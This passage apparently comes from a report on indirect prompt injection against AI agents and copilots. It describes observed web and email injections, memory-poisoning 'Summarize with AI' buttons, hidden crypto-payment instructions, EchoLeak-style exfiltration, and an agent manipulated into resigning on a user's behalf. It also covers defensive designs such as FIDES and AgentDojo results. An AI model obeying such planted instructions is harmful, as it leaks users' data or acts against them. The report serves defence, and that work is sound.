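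Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. Most of the real injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few were crude attempts to steal data. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Because Google's search started from known phrases, it would probably miss injections that read like ordinary work messages, as many in the LLMail-Inject contest did.

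The security company Forcepoint also found live injections on public sites, in a study published the same week as Google's and described in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reports web-based injections too. By the summer there were signs of a profit motive. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

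A search of archived web pages can find hidden instructions, which are attempted attacks, but it can't confirm that they caused harm. That would require evidence that an assistant read and obeyed an instruction, and that someone lost data or money as a result.

The evidence closest to workplace copilots comes from a 2026 Microsoft study of AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. Microsoft found 50 different prompts that 31 companies had used to try to plant recommendations in an assistant's memory. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opened an assistant with a prefilled prompt containing a request for a summary and an instruction to treat the company as a trusted source. If the furniture buyer clicked such a button on a timber merchant's site, her copilot might favour that merchant months later.

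These attacks needed a click, so they were not zero-click. The companies were real businesses, and free tools let them add the buttons with little effort. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief choosing a supplier on a planted recommendation, were hypothetical. Its red team had already listed memory poisoning among the ways agents fail, but that did not stop companies from using it once it became easy.

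The web studies did not cover email, where a zero-click attack on a copilot would most likely begin. Microsoft and Google already scan their customers' email for phishing, so they are best placed to count the injections in it.

### The argument for redesign

Critics of the test-and-repair approach argue roughly as follows:

1. A language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data.
2. Testers can try only a sample of the unlimited ways to write an attack.
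3. Some injections will therefore succeed, so an assistant that reads strangers' text should be unable to do serious damage when one does.

David C made this claim about models when he compared prompt injection with SQL injection. Willison (2025) makes the same point in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, where he objects to Aim's new term, "LLM scope violation", because he sees nothing new in the attack. Research such as ASIDE may eventually weaken the claim, but the argument only requires that current models sometimes fail, and attacks still succeeded against the best models of 2026.

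Testing a sample of attacks can be useful even when the number of possible attacks is large, just as pollsters learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand. But it is less reliable than polling because attackers, unlike voters, look for whatever the sample missed. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point to image recognition, where researchers have worked for over a decade on pictures altered to fool a model and still have no general solution. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both it and its defences depend on current language models.

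One way to limit the damage is to break up the lethal trifecta, which Willison (2025) described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. A thief needs private data, untrusted content and a way to send the data out, so removing any one of them prevents the theft. The buyer's company could keep strangers' email away from her copilot, deny it access to suppliers' prices, or block every way it could send data out. A copilot that could neither read strangers' email nor see suppliers' prices would be of little use to her, so blocking the ways out is usually the least disruptive option.

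The trifecta concerns theft, but some injections do harm without stealing anything, such as the email that made OpenAI's agent resign on the user's behalf. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a broader rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. David C reports a simple version from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that reads someone's text keeps only the privileges that person has. Under this version, the buyer's copilot could not look up a rival's prices while reading a supplier's email, because the supplier can't look them up either.

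The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the remaining risk is too high to accept. People still use email although some of them fall for scams, and OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. David C leaves the decision to the system's owner, and says that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He also warns that prompt injection could repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 after websites had adopted databases without proper protection. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

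Some security researchers are more doubtful about testing. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security says in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". He wants clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow.

### Six ways to limit an agent

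Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that restrict an agent in advance:

| Design | Restriction | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads outside text | Alter the contents of a planned action, such as the wording of an email |
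| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a simple answer, such as yes or no | Make the agent misjudge that document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads the outside text | Distort what the reading model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task before outside text arrives | Alter the contents of a planned action |
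| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Act through retrieved content, since this design targets hostile text in the prompt |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" considers the planning, code and dual-model designs for an email and calendar assistant. According to the paper, the assistant would probably lose little usefulness in most cases, because a stranger's email should rarely determine which actions it takes. If a user asks the copilot to send today's schedule to her boss, it can choose its actions, reading the calendar and then writing one email, before it sees any calendar entry.

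These designs don't close every path. If a user asks for a reply to a hostile email, the injection may still influence the draft, which goes to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the draft could carry hidden data that even a careful user would miss. Their estimates of the designs' usefulness come from reasoning about the designs, so they don't show how often real requests would fail.

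### What FIDES costs in usefulness

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that gives every piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. The paper also measures the drawbacks of this design.

When an agent combines data, the result is labeled untrusted if any source is untrusted, and its label allows only people who may read every source to read it. Suppose the buyer and supplier A may read one email, and the buyer and supplier B may read another. Only the buyer may read both, so the agent may show her a summary of them but not send it to either supplier. Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call and blocks any call that breaks a policy, however persuasive the injection was.

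On their own, such policies would stop most useful work as soon as the agent read an email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the text. If the plan depends on the text, a quarantined model with no tools can read it and answer a narrow question. For example, it can answer yes or no to whether any message asks for a meeting, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

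Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals, using the model GPT-4o. Without policies, an ordinary agent let 152 injections succeed. With policies, both the ordinary agent and FIDES let none succeed. The table shows the share of user tasks each completed when nobody attacked:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
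|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both have policies. Its completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. In the workspace tasks, which are closest to a copilot's, FIDES completes about a fifth fewer than the unprotected agent.

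Some of these failures came from the model. GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary tool calls, and FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68% with the stronger model o1. Newer models may do better. Other failures were intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants from an injection. Only 5% of the workspace tasks required the agent to choose its actions after reading data, compared with about 43% in banking and Slack, so an email copilot may fail fewer tasks with FIDES.

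The count of zero also excludes injections that changed an answer's text without leaking anything or changing the agent's actions. FIDES might not stop a hostile email from putting a false security alert into a summary.

### Do the designs remove the need for testing?

A label system protects only the exits its designers recognise. Microsoft points out that such a system can treat a link to an unapproved server as a public channel, which would cover the kind of leak EchoLeak used. But EchoLeak went through an approved Microsoft service. Similarly, before ReLeak, designers who trusted the code sandbox's network block would have had no reason to label the sandbox as an exit. Someone has to attack the finished product to find such mistakes, but with labels in place, testers can check a limited set of tools and rules instead of every possible wording.

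Labels can also be wrong. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its service labels content from private repositories as trusted, so a hostile file in one would be labeled trusted too. Microsoft's software can ask the user to approve an action it would otherwise block, but the company's own red team often defeated this safeguard. Microsoft's answer is to ask rarely and show the user where the untrusted data came from or who would gain access.

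The strongest argument for continuing to train and test is how much models improved in 2026. The attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark fell by about two-thirds between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If that trend continues, a company might reasonably prefer a small chance of a leak to an assistant that fails at a fifth of its work. Stronger attackers weaken this argument, since Google DeepMind's swarm still beat its best model in about a third of scenarios. The choice also depends on the data, because some leaks are harmless while others, such as a leaked merger plan, could cost a company more than the copilot ever saved.

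### Which redesigns have reached products

FIDES has reached developers, mostly as an experiment. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. Developers have to switch it on and label their own data sources. The software treats any unlabeled tool as trusted and public. Once untrusted text enters the conversation, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes that text.

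Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant. Users have to turn on an experimental setting, and the policies cover only selected tools from GitHub's server. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to selected tools in Work IQ, which connects agents to workplace services such as email and Teams.

Copilots for office workers have changed less. For example, Microsoft has blocked routes for data to leave, and Google limits which tools Gemini may use in sequence. Microsoft's rule against outside email goes further because it removes one part of the trifecta, but it is still an optional preview. Atlas users can choose a logged-out mode, which keeps the agent away from their accounts, or a "Watch mode" that requires them to confirm sensitive actions. In July 2025, Microsoft called its research on FIDES and the design patterns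 part of the foundation for its next generation of defences.
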